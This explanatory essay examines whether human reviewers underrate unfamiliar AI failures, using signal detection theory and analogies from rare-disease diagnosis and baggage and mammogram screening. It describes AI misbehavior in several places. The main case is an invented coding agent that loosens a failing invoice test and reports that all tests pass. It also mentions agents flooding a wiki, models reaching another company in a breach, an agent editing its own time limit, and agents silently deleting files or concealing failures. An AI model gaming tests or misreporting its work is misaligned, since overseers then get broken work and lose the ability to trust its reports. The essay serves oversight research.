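# How unfamiliarity with rare failure types skews human ratings of AI behavior

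## What would it mean to judge an unfamiliar AI failure too leniently?

Companies that build AI systems rely on human reviewers to judge what those systems do. Some reviewers compare a chatbot's answers or try to provoke a model into bad behavior. Others read the logs of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, or approve or stop an agent's actions while it works. Their judgments are useful only if they grade serious failures as serious, but a reviewer's grade may depend on whether they have seen that kind of failure before. This worry draws on a common belief that doctors underrate diseases they seldom see. No experiment seems to have compared how people grade familiar and unfamiliar AI failures of equal severity, so much of the evidence has to come from analogies with other fields.

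### What the judgments decide

A preference rater reads two answers from a model and picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use its predictions to steer the first. They also use human labels to train safety filters on what to block. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes these uses and adds that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a particular field. In a dataset that small, one rater's blind spot could do real damage.

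Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system fail, and often grade the results. These are usually summarized as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a person or an automated judge counts as successful, which can bear on whether the system is fit to deploy. Other reviewers read transcripts after the work is over, which Passi and Singh (2026) call post-hoc auditing in *The Oversight Fallacy*. Problems these reviewers flag can end up in an incident report. OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six incident reports. It covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, which is behavior that departs from what developers or users intended.

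*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of people who oversee deployed systems: those who override single outputs in real time, those who watch for patterns over many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce rules. The real-time overseer is often the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users have to approve an agent's steps while trying to do their own work, and that many stop paying close attention to what they approve. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires overseers to have the power to change the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions, as well as good judgment.

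### One edited test, three mistakes

In an invented transcript, a company asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in its invoicing software. The agent rewrites the rounding code and runs the software's 212 automated tests. One fails because an invoice that should total $19.99 comes to $20.01. The agent then loosens that test to accept any total within five cents, reruns all the tests, and reports that all 212 pass. Although the report is true, the software still gets invoices wrong. This is called reward hacking, where an AI scores well on a measure by defeating the measure's purpose.

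One reviewer never notices the test edit, which takes up two lines in a log of several hundred. She reads the closing message, glances at the new rounding code and passes the work. We can't tell from her verdict how seriously she takes edited tests, because she didn't know she was judging one.

A colleague sees the edit and does not count it as a failure, because programmers often change outdated tests and a five-cent tolerance looks like a sensible addition. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, notes that changes to the machinery that runs the tests can be cheating or legitimate compatibility work. Written taxonomies do not always classify behavior as an outsider would. In *FrogNano* (2026), an account of training a small coding agent, relaxing a check in a graded test file counts as a reward-hacking signal. Claiming that the tests pass when the log contains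 no passing run is classed as "reporting only", so if the invented agent had skipped the edit and just claimed success, that scheme would have recorded the claim but left it out of the final signals.

Something close to this happened at OpenAI in 2026. The company's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment but did not disclose it, explaining that it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The example is imperfect because the decision may have had little to do with how serious anyone thought the wiki posts were. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership kept quiet while handling the fallout from a separate breach, in which its models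 had reached the AI company Hugging Face.

A third reviewer notices the edited test, calls it a failure, and rates its seriousness 2 out of 10 where a well-founded standard would give 7. Gaps like this can exist even when raters agree reasonably well. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators rated the harmfulness of answers from eight model releases, and for several of the models, almost all their disagreements were between neighboring categories. They broadly agreed on which answers were more harmful than others but differed on how harmful the answers were.

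From here on, leniency means grading a noticed failure as less serious than a well-founded standard warrants. The reviewer who gave a 2 was lenient, and the man who saw the edit and excused it was an extreme case. The woman who overlooked the edit was not lenient, though she also passed the transcript without comment. Nobody can tell these two apart from their verdicts alone, and they need different help. A display that highlights changes to test files would help her a lot, but it wouldn't help him because he already saw the edit. He needs a rule, or an argument, about when an agent may change a test.

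### Rare, unfamiliar, unlike human error, silent

Calling AI failures "unusual" also conflates several things. One is rarity, meaning that a failure makes up a small share of the cases a reviewer sees. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in 5 of them the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The compilers picked many of the cases for interest, so the share is presumably far smaller in a day's ordinary transcripts.

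A failure is unfamiliar if the reviewer has rarely or never encountered or learned about that kind of failure, however common it is. The wiki posts are an example, because someone assigned to read that wiki's edit log would have found thousands of instances and might still have had no category for them.

Some failures are unlike human error. Mitchell and colleagues describe tool hallucination, in which an agent invents a nonexistent software tool or misreports what a real one returned. People misuse programs, but they rarely report results from a program that doesn't exist. Other failures are silent, producing no error message, failed test or complaint. The same paper mentions agents that delete files without notice and agent reports that conceal failures. It also cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. Reviewers with that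 habit would approve the invoice agent's work.

A failure can have some of these properties without the others. A deleted folder may turn up only once in ten thousand transcripts, but every reviewer will know what it is. Invented tools become familiar to anyone who reads tool logs all week, though they remain an odd mistake by human standards, and they are not silent if the program crashes when the agent calls them. The edited invoice test is silent because the edit removed the only warning. It is also a very human thing to do, since a programmer facing a deadline might do the same. A software engineer will recognize it, but a preference rater who has never written code may not. Whether it is rare depends on which agents and tasks fill the queue. Familiarity depends on the reviewer, so an employer can increase it with an afternoon's teaching without changing how rare the failure is.

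### Oversight as signal detection

Signal detection theory is a standard way for psychologists to separate how well someone can see a problem from how ready they are to call it one. It describes a judge who weighs uncertain evidence and reports a problem once the evidence passes a threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that the theory suits human oversight because oversight reduces risk only if people reliably detect a system's errors. Gaube and colleagues build on this by describing an overseer who gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. This process can fail at different points. A summary screen that leaves out file changes makes those cues unavailable, while a long log makes them hard to detect. A reviewer who has never heard of reward hacking may detect the changes but interpret them as tidying up.

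Suppose three reviewers read the same 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain an edited test and 900 are sound. The numbers are invented.

| Reviewer | Failures flagged (hits) | Failures passed (misses) | Sound work flagged (false alarms) | Sound work passed | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 15 | 885 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
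| C | 50 | 50 | 297 | 603 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, describes sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion as where the overseer draws the line between them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives formulas for both, for people who check AI-assisted work. The formulas convert the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into z-scores, which are their positions on a bell curve in standard deviations. Sensitivity (d′) is the hit-rate z-score minus the false-alarm z-score, and the criterion is minus half the sum of the two. Reviewer A has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, so the z-scores are 0.84 and −1.28, d′ is 2.12, and the criterion is 0.22. A higher criterion means the reviewer demands more evidence before flagging.

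B and C miss the same 50 percent of failures. B can tell the transcripts apart as well as A can but wants much more evidence. C draws the line where A does and hardly sees a difference. Asking B to flag on thinner evidence would fix most of the problem, while asking C to do so would mainly produce more false alarms. Plain accuracy gives a badly misleading picture here: A judges 89 percent of the transcripts correctly and B 93.5 percent, so a reviewer who lets half the failures through comes out on top, simply because sound work is so much more common. (Where the line ought to sit depends on how common failures are and on what each mistake costs.)

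The method is unreliable when failures are few. A reviewer who meets two and misses both has a hit rate of zero, and the z-score of zero is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution* recommends adding a half to the count of hits and one to the number of failures, which keeps the z-score finite, but two cases are still too few for a reliable estimate. The counts also reveal little about why a failure got through. Someone who notices every edited test and excuses every one has the same hit rate as someone who notices none, so an investigator has to ask reviewers what they saw. A reviewer who flags the edit but calls it trivial is counted as a hit, so the hit rate doesn't reflect that leniency.

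### Lenient compared with what?

Somebody has to know the right number before they can say that 2 out of 10 is too low. Langer and colleagues raise the equivalent problem for unfair outputs, where an organization must choose a standard of fairness before it can count how many its overseers detect.

Expert consensus is the obvious candidate for a standard of severity. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written answers to mental-health prompts under a shared rubric. The psychiatrists scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a reliability measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a lenient grade could do the most harm. Their ratings differed in consistent directions rather than randomly, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews linked the gaps to different clinical philosophies, such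 as putting safety first or putting the patient's engagement first, so an average of the ratings may be a position that none of them holds. A benchmark developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) had similar trouble with clinical experts and ran many training sessions with group discussion to bring them into agreement. Three raters in one field are limited evidence, and software engineers would probably agree more readily that the invoice test should have stayed as it was. But if a failure is new to everyone, there may be no experts to ask.

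Another option is to judge a failure by the harm that follows. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) scores agents that operate computers from 0 to 100 on how harmful the actual outcome was. This ties the grade to real events, but it also makes the grade depend partly on luck. The loosened test does no damage if an accountant catches the invoices and a good deal if nobody does, even though the agent behaved identically in both cases. Harm can also appear long after the reviewer has submitted a grade. Passi and Singh recount how The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI, tried to edit its code to extend a time limit instead of making its experiments faster. They treat this as a failure without mentioning any damage. The wiki posts raise the same difficulty for regulators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies five days to report a serious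 cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, and as The Next Web observed, a wiki full of agent posts doesn't fit clearly into either category.

Reviewers can apply a written scale without waiting. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of hijacked agents from L0 to L6 by whether the action was reversible, whether it reached another party or shared state, and whether it expanded anyone's privileges. Three language models that applied the scale matched a rule-based program's grade in 86 to 97 percent of episodes, so it is at least usable. The scale wasn't made for cases like the invoice agent, which had no attacker behind it. If applied anyway, the agent's edit, which is easy to undo, would be L2 in a private copy of the code and L4 in a shared one. The misleading sign-off changes neither grade. The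 severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has columns for physical harm, financial loss, privacy and much else, but none for deceiving an overseer. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* does grade deception, by how much oversight it would take to catch. A reviewer who treats the sign-off as minor could therefore be accurate by one scale and too lenient by another.

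Raters also need enough knowledge to apply a scale. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) labeled 1,040 model responses under a written criterion and found that how well annotators could apply it depended on what they knew. An annotator who programs can tell whether a piece of code would run, but may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. This is a reflection on the labeling work rather than a measurement, but it describes how unfamiliarity can lead a rater to accept a failure even under a fixed standard. The measured attack success rate also depends on the cutoff. Using one automated judge's scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a rate of 4.6 percent when they counted scores of 3 or higher as successful attacks, and 1.3 percent when they counted only 5s.

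It is possible to give up on the true number and compare reviewers with one another. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, do this for hate speech with a model from educational and psychological testing:

log-odds of choosing the next category up = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the survey question, τ is the threshold for that category, and α describes the rater. α is called "severity", but a rater with a high α is less likely to call a comment hateful and is therefore more lenient. Such a model can identify a reviewer who is more lenient than colleagues on the same material, but not a team whose members are all equally lenient. If nobody on the team has seen an edited test before and everyone underrates it by the same amount, the model gives the edited test a lower θ, and the failure appears less serious than it was.

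## Do doctors judge rare diseases too leniently?

The belief that doctors underrate diseases they seldom see could refer to any of the mistakes that the three reviewers made with the invoice agent. A doctor may never think of the disease, may consider it and dismiss it, or may diagnose it correctly but treat it as milder than it is. Only the last is leniency in the sense used here. Most of the medical research concerns doctors who did not make the correct diagnosis.

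### Missing the disease

People with rare diseases often wait years to learn what they have. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, analyzed a survey by EURORDIS, an alliance of patient organizations, of 6,507 patients and relatives in 41 European countries. All the patients had a confirmed diagnosis of a rare disease, which in Europe means one that affects fewer than 5 people in 10,000. Diagnosis took an average of 4.7 years from the first symptoms. The median was about nine months, because a minority with very long waits pulls the average up, but a quarter of the patients waited more than five years. On average, patients first saw a professional about five months after symptoms began, and the remaining 4.3 years passed inside the health system. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, a study of 7,909 patients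 in southern Italy, reports a shorter average of 3.4 years.

In the EURORDIS survey, 73 percent of respondents reported at least one misdiagnosis. Misdiagnosis included cases where doctors blamed another physical disease or a psychological problem, and cases where they neglected the symptoms or did not take them seriously. Because the figure combines these cases, it can't show how many doctors were lenient.

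The survey also doesn't show that rarity causes the delay, because it had no comparison group of people with common diseases. Such comparisons are scarce. In *Evidence of inequities experienced by the rare disease community*, Briscoe, Martin Pintado and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies and found so little comparative data that they had to include studies without any. Doctors miss common diseases too. Croskerry notes in *Diagnostic Failure* that for 65 years, autopsies have found a wrong diagnosis in about 40 percent of cases, though doctors may be more likely to request an autopsy when a death puzzles them.

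In the EURORDIS survey, the rarest diseases, with fewer than 1 case in 100,000 people, did not take significantly longer to diagnose than the others. The age at which symptoms began made a much bigger difference. People whose symptoms began between the ages of 10 and 19 waited 10.4 years on average, while those whose symptoms began at 50 or later waited about seven months. Diseases that came on suddenly and needed urgent care had somewhat shorter delays. Some delays that seem to be caused by rarity may therefore be caused by slow or confusing symptoms, or by adults assuming that teenagers don't get seriously ill.

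Doctors report knowing little about rare diseases. *Knowledge and awareness of rare diseases among healthcare professionals* (McGeown, Slater and Hasson, 2026) reviewed 25 studies and found low or patchy knowledge nearly everywhere, though one Mexican study was an exception. In a Polish study, 94.6 percent of physicians called their own knowledge insufficient or very poor.

However, people's claims about their own knowledge are a poor guide to what they know. Sinan, Mihdawi and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge and Awareness of Rare Diseases Among Healthcare Professionals*, asked 333 hospital staff in Bahrain, a quarter of them physicians, how much they knew about rare diseases and then gave them a seven-question quiz. More than half claimed moderate knowledge, but the average score was 1.5 out of 7, and physicians averaged 1.7. Claimed knowledge only weakly predicted quiz scores, with a correlation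 of 0.19 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But the quiz covered general facts, such as how many rare diseases exist and what share of them drugs can treat, so a pediatrician could get every question wrong and still recognize cystic fibrosis.

Researchers disagree about how much ignorance matters. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases* summarizes a study of 324 patients in Galicia, Spain, which identified doctors' lack of knowledge or experience as the main cause of delay. But Croskerry, who writes about errors in emergency medicine, thinks doctors have usually heard of the disease they miss, and that the more common problem is failing to consider it. *Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations Should Include Lessons Learnt* cites research that found the same among specialists who missed serious conditions.

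Both could be right, because they have different diseases in mind. There are about 7,000 rare diseases, most of them genetic, and nobody can learn them all. But an emergency doctor's most dangerous misses include aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, which medical students learn about early. Radiologists who miss cancers in screening are a third case, since they know exactly what they are looking for. Croskerry attributes part of the problem to memory. A doctor easily thinks of a diagnosis made last week, but not of one that hasn't come up for years, unless the doctor once missed it with terrible results.

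Reviewers of AI agents could miss reward hacking because they have never heard of it, or because they have stopped thinking of it after reading several hundred honest transcripts. A lesson on reward hacking would help the first group, but it would do little for a software engineer in the second group who already knows all about it.

### Backing away from a zebra

Medical schools teach students to think of horses, not zebras, when they hear hoofbeats, meaning that they should look for common causes before rare ones. In "zebra retreat", a term that medical writers usually credit to Croskerry, a doctor considers a rare disease, has good evidence for it, and drops the diagnosis anyway. Admired Leadership, a website that applies the idea to managers, gives some likely motives: doctors worry that colleagues will doubt them, think them unrealistic, or accuse them of wasting time and money. The website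 is a weak source, and the existence of the term doesn't show how often doctors do this. Still, the motives are plausible, and knowing more about the disease would not remove them. A reviewer who suspects that an agent has gamed its tests has similar reasons to drop the matter if they would have to convince a skeptical engineering team.

Croskerry (2002) describes a related habit called playing the odds, in which a doctor rules out a disease because it is rare, without any evidence against it. He concedes that this usually works because harmless conditions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, but an aortic dissection can look like constipation in its early stages.

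An invented example shows why playing the odds is both sensible and risky. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients with a certain pain has a dissection, and that a particular sign is 20 times as common in those patients as in the rest. By Bayes' rule, the sign raises the odds of a dissection from 1 to 999 to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2 percent. A doctor who sees the sign and says "probably not a dissection" will be right about 98 times in 100. Scanning everyone with the sign would take about 50 scans to find each dissection. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a scan costs and how much harm a missed dissection does, but a doctor who plays the odds considers only the probability.

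In signal-detection terms, this doctor has a high criterion, meaning that they need strong evidence before acting on a possible dissection. They may still consider a dissection the worst thing that could be wrong with the patient. The doctor has misjudged what to do about a small probability, which might look like leniency to someone who saw only the discharge papers.

### How serious is tularemia?

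The best evidence that people underrate unfamiliar diseases comes from a study of students. In *Medicine in the Popular Press*, Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008) paired five infectious diseases that the North American press had covered heavily with five that it had seldom mentioned. They matched each pair as closely as they could on symptoms, deadliness and how the disease spreads. For example, they paired Lyme disease with human babesiosis, which people also catch from ticks.

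Fifty-two psychology undergraduates rated how serious each disease was, from 1 to 10. They also said how sure they were that it was a disease at all, from 1 to 4, and estimated how many people out of 1,000 in their age group would get it in the next year. Some of them saw only the names, while others also read a short description that covered symptoms, transmission, case numbers and deaths. Young and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 43 first-year medical students. Both groups gave the much-reported disease a higher average seriousness rating in every pair:

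| Much-reported / little-reported disease | Undergraduates | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax / tularemia | 7.77 / 5.79 | 8.46 / 6.12 |
| West Nile virus / yellow fever | 8.44 / 7.60 | 7.52 / 7.18 |
| Avian flu / hantavirus | 7.81 / 7.18 | 8.01 / 7.45 |
| SARS / Lassa fever | 8.80 / 7.02 | 8.95 / 6.68 |
| Lyme disease / human babesiosis | 6.35 / 5.69 | 6.74 / 5.07 |
| All five pairs | 7.81 / 6.66 | 7.94 / 6.50 |

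The students thought a disease was more serious the more often newspapers and magazines had mentioned it. The correlation was 0.70 among the undergraduates and 0.65 among the medical students.

The students would have been right if the famous diseases really were worse. To check, Young and colleagues gave 12 psychology graduate students descriptions of each pair without the names and asked which disease was worse. They picked the little-reported one 78 percent of the time. These graduate students weren't infectious-disease specialists, and a forced choice doesn't measure how much worse one disease is than another, but the result makes it hard to argue that the first two groups judged the diseases accurately.

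The undergraduates were also less sure that the little-reported infections were diseases, rating them 2.74 out of 4 against 3.04 for the others. This looks like a mild form of the mistake the reviewer made when they saw the edited test and didn't count it as a failure. The pattern didn't hold for every pair of infections, since the undergraduates were surer about tularemia than about anthrax.

Young and colleagues varied news coverage, which is different from how often a doctor sees a disease. The undergraduates expected the two sets of diseases to be about equally common, at 25.2 and 25.7 cases per 1,000 people, and the medical students' estimates for the two sets did not differ significantly. Hardly any of the students would have seen a case of anthrax or tularemia, but they had all heard of anthrax. We can therefore learn about the effect of unfamiliarity from this experiment, but little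 about the effect of rarity.

It's also unclear which ratings were off. News reports may have raised the ratings for anthrax, since they tend to be about people dying of it, or unfamiliarity may have lowered the ratings for tularemia. Someone who has no idea what tularemia is may also just pick a number near the middle of the scale, and the undergraduates' average of 5.79 is very close to the middle. If that happened, the rating would reflect ignorance rather than a belief that tularemia is mild.

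Undergraduates who read the written descriptions still rated the famous diseases as more serious, but by a much smaller margin, which suggests that a lack of information explains a good part of the gap. The descriptions made no significant difference to the medical students' ratings. Young and colleagues suggest that these students already knew the facts, but if so, it is odd that they rated tularemia more than two points below anthrax. Perhaps 43 people were too few to reveal a change. First-year students have also treated few patients, if any, so their ratings are weak evidence about practicing doctors.

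### When rarity makes a disease look worse

Some evidence suggests that rarity by itself has the opposite effect. In *Judging Health Status*, Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle (1986) gave students a bogus test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. They led some students to believe that few of those tested had it, and others that most did. Students who thought it was rare judged it more serious. That seems a natural inference, because a condition that most people have can't be very bad if most people are fine.

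This is consistent with the tularemia result. The deficiency was made up, so it was equally unfamiliar to everyone, and only its apparent rarity changed. In the study of media coverage, the diseases seemed about equally rare but differed in familiarity. An unfamiliar disease could therefore seem less serious than a famous one, yet seem more serious once someone learns that few people get it.

It is less clear whether doctors also take rarity as a sign of seriousness. In *Commonsense Epidemiology*, Jemmott, Croyle and Ditto (1988) questioned physicians, but they asked about real disorders. Rare disorders may be worse on average, so a doctor who rates them as more serious could be well informed.

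An unfamiliar name can also make a condition sound worse, the reverse of what happened with tularemia. Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008), in *The Role of Medical Language in Changing Public Perceptions of Illness*, gave 52 undergraduates either the everyday name or the medical name of various conditions. Medical names that had only recently come into popular use, such as "androgenic alopecia" for male pattern baldness, raised the average seriousness rating from 3.8 to 5.0 out of 10 and lowered the estimated number of cases from 122 to 68 per 1,000. The students may have inferred seriousness from rarity, rarity from seriousness, or both from the names' Greek and Latin roots. For four better-established conditions of modest severity, including sore throat and celiac disease, the medical name cut the estimated number of cases by about half without significantly changing how serious the condition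 seemed.

AI failures can have informal or technical names. "Reward hacking" might sound like a harmless trick to a reviewer who has never met the term, while a more technical name for the same act of editing a test might alarm them. Results from one list of names are weak evidence for predicting either reaction.

The closest evidence on how doctors grade a rare disease they have already diagnosed comes from a German study of tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disorder that causes tumors in many organs and affects about 1 in 6,000 newborns. In *Patients’ and physicians’ awareness of clinical symptoms and disease severity*, Sauter, Weber and colleagues (2024) asked patients or their caregivers, and the patients' doctors, to rate the severity of the patient's disease from 1 to 10. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.77. This doesn't rule out general leniency, because the correlation would be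 perfect even if doctors always rated the disease two points lower than their patients did. But only 5 of the 90 pairs of ratings differed by four points or more, and in all five the doctor gave the higher rating.

Twelve percent of these doctors could not say whether their patient had a type of kidney tumor that is a major cause of illness and death in tuberous sclerosis. Doctors outside specialist centers answered "unknown" more often than those inside. Doctors can apparently have such gaps in their knowledge and still broadly agree with their patients about how bad the disease is.

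The sample probably overstates how well doctors grade rare diseases. The questionnaires went out through a patient organization, only about 15 percent came back, and a third of the doctors worked at specialist centers. All of them had at least one patient with tuberous sclerosis. Surgeons who often perform an operation tend to get better results, and these doctors may likewise have graded the disease well because they knew it. Since the disease was already familiar to them despite being rare, the study doesn't show how a doctor would grade a first case.

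### Pain and the shifting scale

Doctors do seem to underrate pain, which is common and familiar to them. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* (Alotaibi, Aljahany et al., 2022), emergency physicians at two Saudi hospitals estimated the pain of 77 patients without asking the patients for a number. On a scale from 0 to 10, the doctors' average was 6.3 and the patients' was 7.0. Doctors rated the pain lower than the patient did in 70 percent of cases, the same in 13 percent and higher in 17 percent.

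Doctors and patients disagreed more than the averages suggest. When doctors guessed too low, they gave an average of 5.9 to patients who reported 8.2. In the remaining cases, they gave 7.2 to patients who reported 4.1. Some of this may be guesswork, which tends to be too low for severe pain and too high for mild pain. Alotaibi and colleagues treat the patient's report as the standard for most of their paper, but suggest at one point that the doctors may have been more objective, because the patients whose pain they underestimated improved the most after treatment.

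A popular explanation is that experience changes what the numbers on a pain scale mean. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* (Dirupo, Totaro et al., 2021) describes the idea that people who see severe suffering every day gradually revise their idea of extreme pain. A patient whose worst injury was a sprained ankle might call a kidney stone a 9, while a doctor who has treated people with extensive burns calls it a 6. They could agree about how much the kidney stone hurts and still write down different numbers. The difference matters if the hospital gives strong painkillers only at 7 and above.

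The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Dirupo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which underestimation grew with experience. In their own first experiment, 120 people rated video clips of faces in pain. Fifth- and sixth-year medical students gave lower ratings than first- and second-year students, as the explanation predicts, but did not differ significantly from people with no medical training. The first- and second-year students rated the pain higher than everyone else did. In a second experiment with 52 people, senior students and laypeople gave similar ratings, although brain scans showed weaker responses to the painful faces in the students. In the Saudi hospitals, doctors who underestimated a patient's pain had worked in emergency departments for 7.5 years on average, against 7.3 years for those who didn't. Doctors may also give lower pain ratings because they suspect exaggeration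 or worry about the side effects of strong painkillers.

If the shifting scale is real, it counts against the belief that doctors underrate what they seldom see, because this leniency comes from seeing many serious cases. The reviewer who gave the edited invoice test 2 out of 10 might never have seen reward hacking before. He might equally have spent the past month reading about agents that deleted customers' files, so that a five-cent tolerance no longer seems serious. Explaining why edited tests matter could correct his rating in the first case, but in the second he may need a reminder of what a 2 and a 7 are supposed to look like.

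The medical comparison holds up best for recognition. Doctors can take years to identify a rare disease, and they may drop the right diagnosis after considering it. There is little evidence that they regard a rare disease as mild once they have diagnosed it. The student ratings do support a narrower worry, that people underrate a danger when they know little more than its name. If a reviewer gives an unfamiliar AI failure a low severity rating, the employer should check whether the reviewer understood what the agent did before deciding that the reviewer's standards are too low.

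## Why do people miss rare targets they know how to recognise?

Baggage screeners know what guns look like, and radiologists who screen for breast cancer know what tumors look like, but both still miss some. Experiments suggest that they miss a larger share when there are fewer to find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain the target. If the effect applies to AI oversight, a reviewer who understands reward hacking well could still miss an edited test because almost no other transcript that week contained reward hacking.

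### Twenty threats in a thousand bags

Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies how people search for things, ran several of the best-known experiments. In one he describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, members of the public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20 percent of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40 percent when only 2 percent of the bags did, even though the weapons were the same both times.

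Wolfe compares this to looking for lions. Someone who agrees to watch for lions in a Minneapolis park will glance around briefly and probably say nothing about a flash of light brown fur. On the Serengeti, the same person might search all day and shout on seeing the same flash of fur. Both reactions are sensible, given how many lions live in each place.

People may also miss rare targets because, after answering "no threat" hundreds of times in a row, they start answering too fast to be accurate. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tested this in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* by putting threats in 98 percent of the bags. If frequency alone made answers faster, the volunteers should have rushed their "yes" answers. They didn't, but they became much slower to say "no" and raised more false alarms.

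In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert made threats gradually more and less common over 1,000 trials. As threats grew rarer, the volunteers demanded more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion) and said "no" faster. Both changes reversed as threats grew more common. The volunteers' sensitivity, or how well they could tell threats from harmless objects, stayed about the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons and also found a large shift in criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity. Small studies with dramatic results may have inflated the average shift.

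### Known cancers in a working clinic

Volunteers who look for pretend weapons have little at stake. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts also miss rare targets in their real jobs. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with known answers, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of a Boston hospital under fictitious names. One of the hospital's 14 radiologists read each test case. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognizing a test case.

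Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half the cases now had cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

| | Clinic (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The clinic missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so someone with the right training could see the tumors. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

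The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, a false alarm sends a healthy woman for more tests, while in the laboratory it has no consequences for patients, so the radiologists had a second reason to flag more freely there. They may also have concentrated harder in the laboratory because they knew that someone would score their answers. Evans and colleagues think motivation would, if anything, have been stronger in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Raising prevalence in the clinic itself would have been a cleaner test, but they considered it impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half the screening patients had cancer.

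The rates in the table also leave some doubt about the mechanism. The criterion calculated from them is 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which is the expected shift, but sensitivity is also lower in the clinic, at 1.4 against 1.8. With only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, the difference in sensitivity may be noise, or the radiologists may have examined images less thoroughly during a normal working day.

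Wolfe suggests that low prevalence may cause about half of the cancers that screening misses. This extrapolation is rough because it relies on the clinic's 30 percent miss rate being close to published estimates of 20 to 30 percent for screening, but the test set contained fairly subtle cancers that a radiologist had picked for the study. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe notes similar effects among specialists who read cervical cancer tests and among newly trained airport screeners, so the basic finding doesn't depend on one hospital.

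### Demanding more, looking less

Wolfe and Van Wert explain the low-prevalence effect with two thresholds. The first, the criterion, is how much evidence a searcher needs before reporting an object, such as how closely a dark shape in a bag must resemble a knife. The second, the quitting threshold, determines how long the searcher keeps looking before deciding that the bag is safe. When threats are rare, people need more evidence to report an object and also stop searching sooner.

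Eye tracking can separate these explanations because it shows whether a person looked at the target they missed. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier study in which 10 percent of displays contained a target. In 76 percent of the misses, the person never looked directly at the target. In the rest, they looked at it but didn't report it.

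Hit and false-alarm rates alone don't distinguish well between inspecting fewer objects and demanding more evidence. Someone who inspects fewer objects will find fewer weapons, but will also mistake fewer hair dryers for weapons. Both rates fall, just as they would if the person had inspected everything and demanded more evidence. Failure to inspect objects may therefore account for much of a measured shift in criterion.

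Giving up early can't be the whole explanation. Becker and colleagues had people watch for a letter T or L among 24 shapes that drifted across a screen for 24 minutes. Viewers had no "nothing here" button and no way to end the search, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. The increase was about as large as for people who searched still pictures. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, also found that people monitoring items that gradually changed color missed more targets and responded more slowly when targets were rare. Becker and colleagues suspect that rarity affects an earlier step, in which the brain picks out objects for a closer look. When targets are rare, an object would have to stand out more, or look more like the target, to be picked out.

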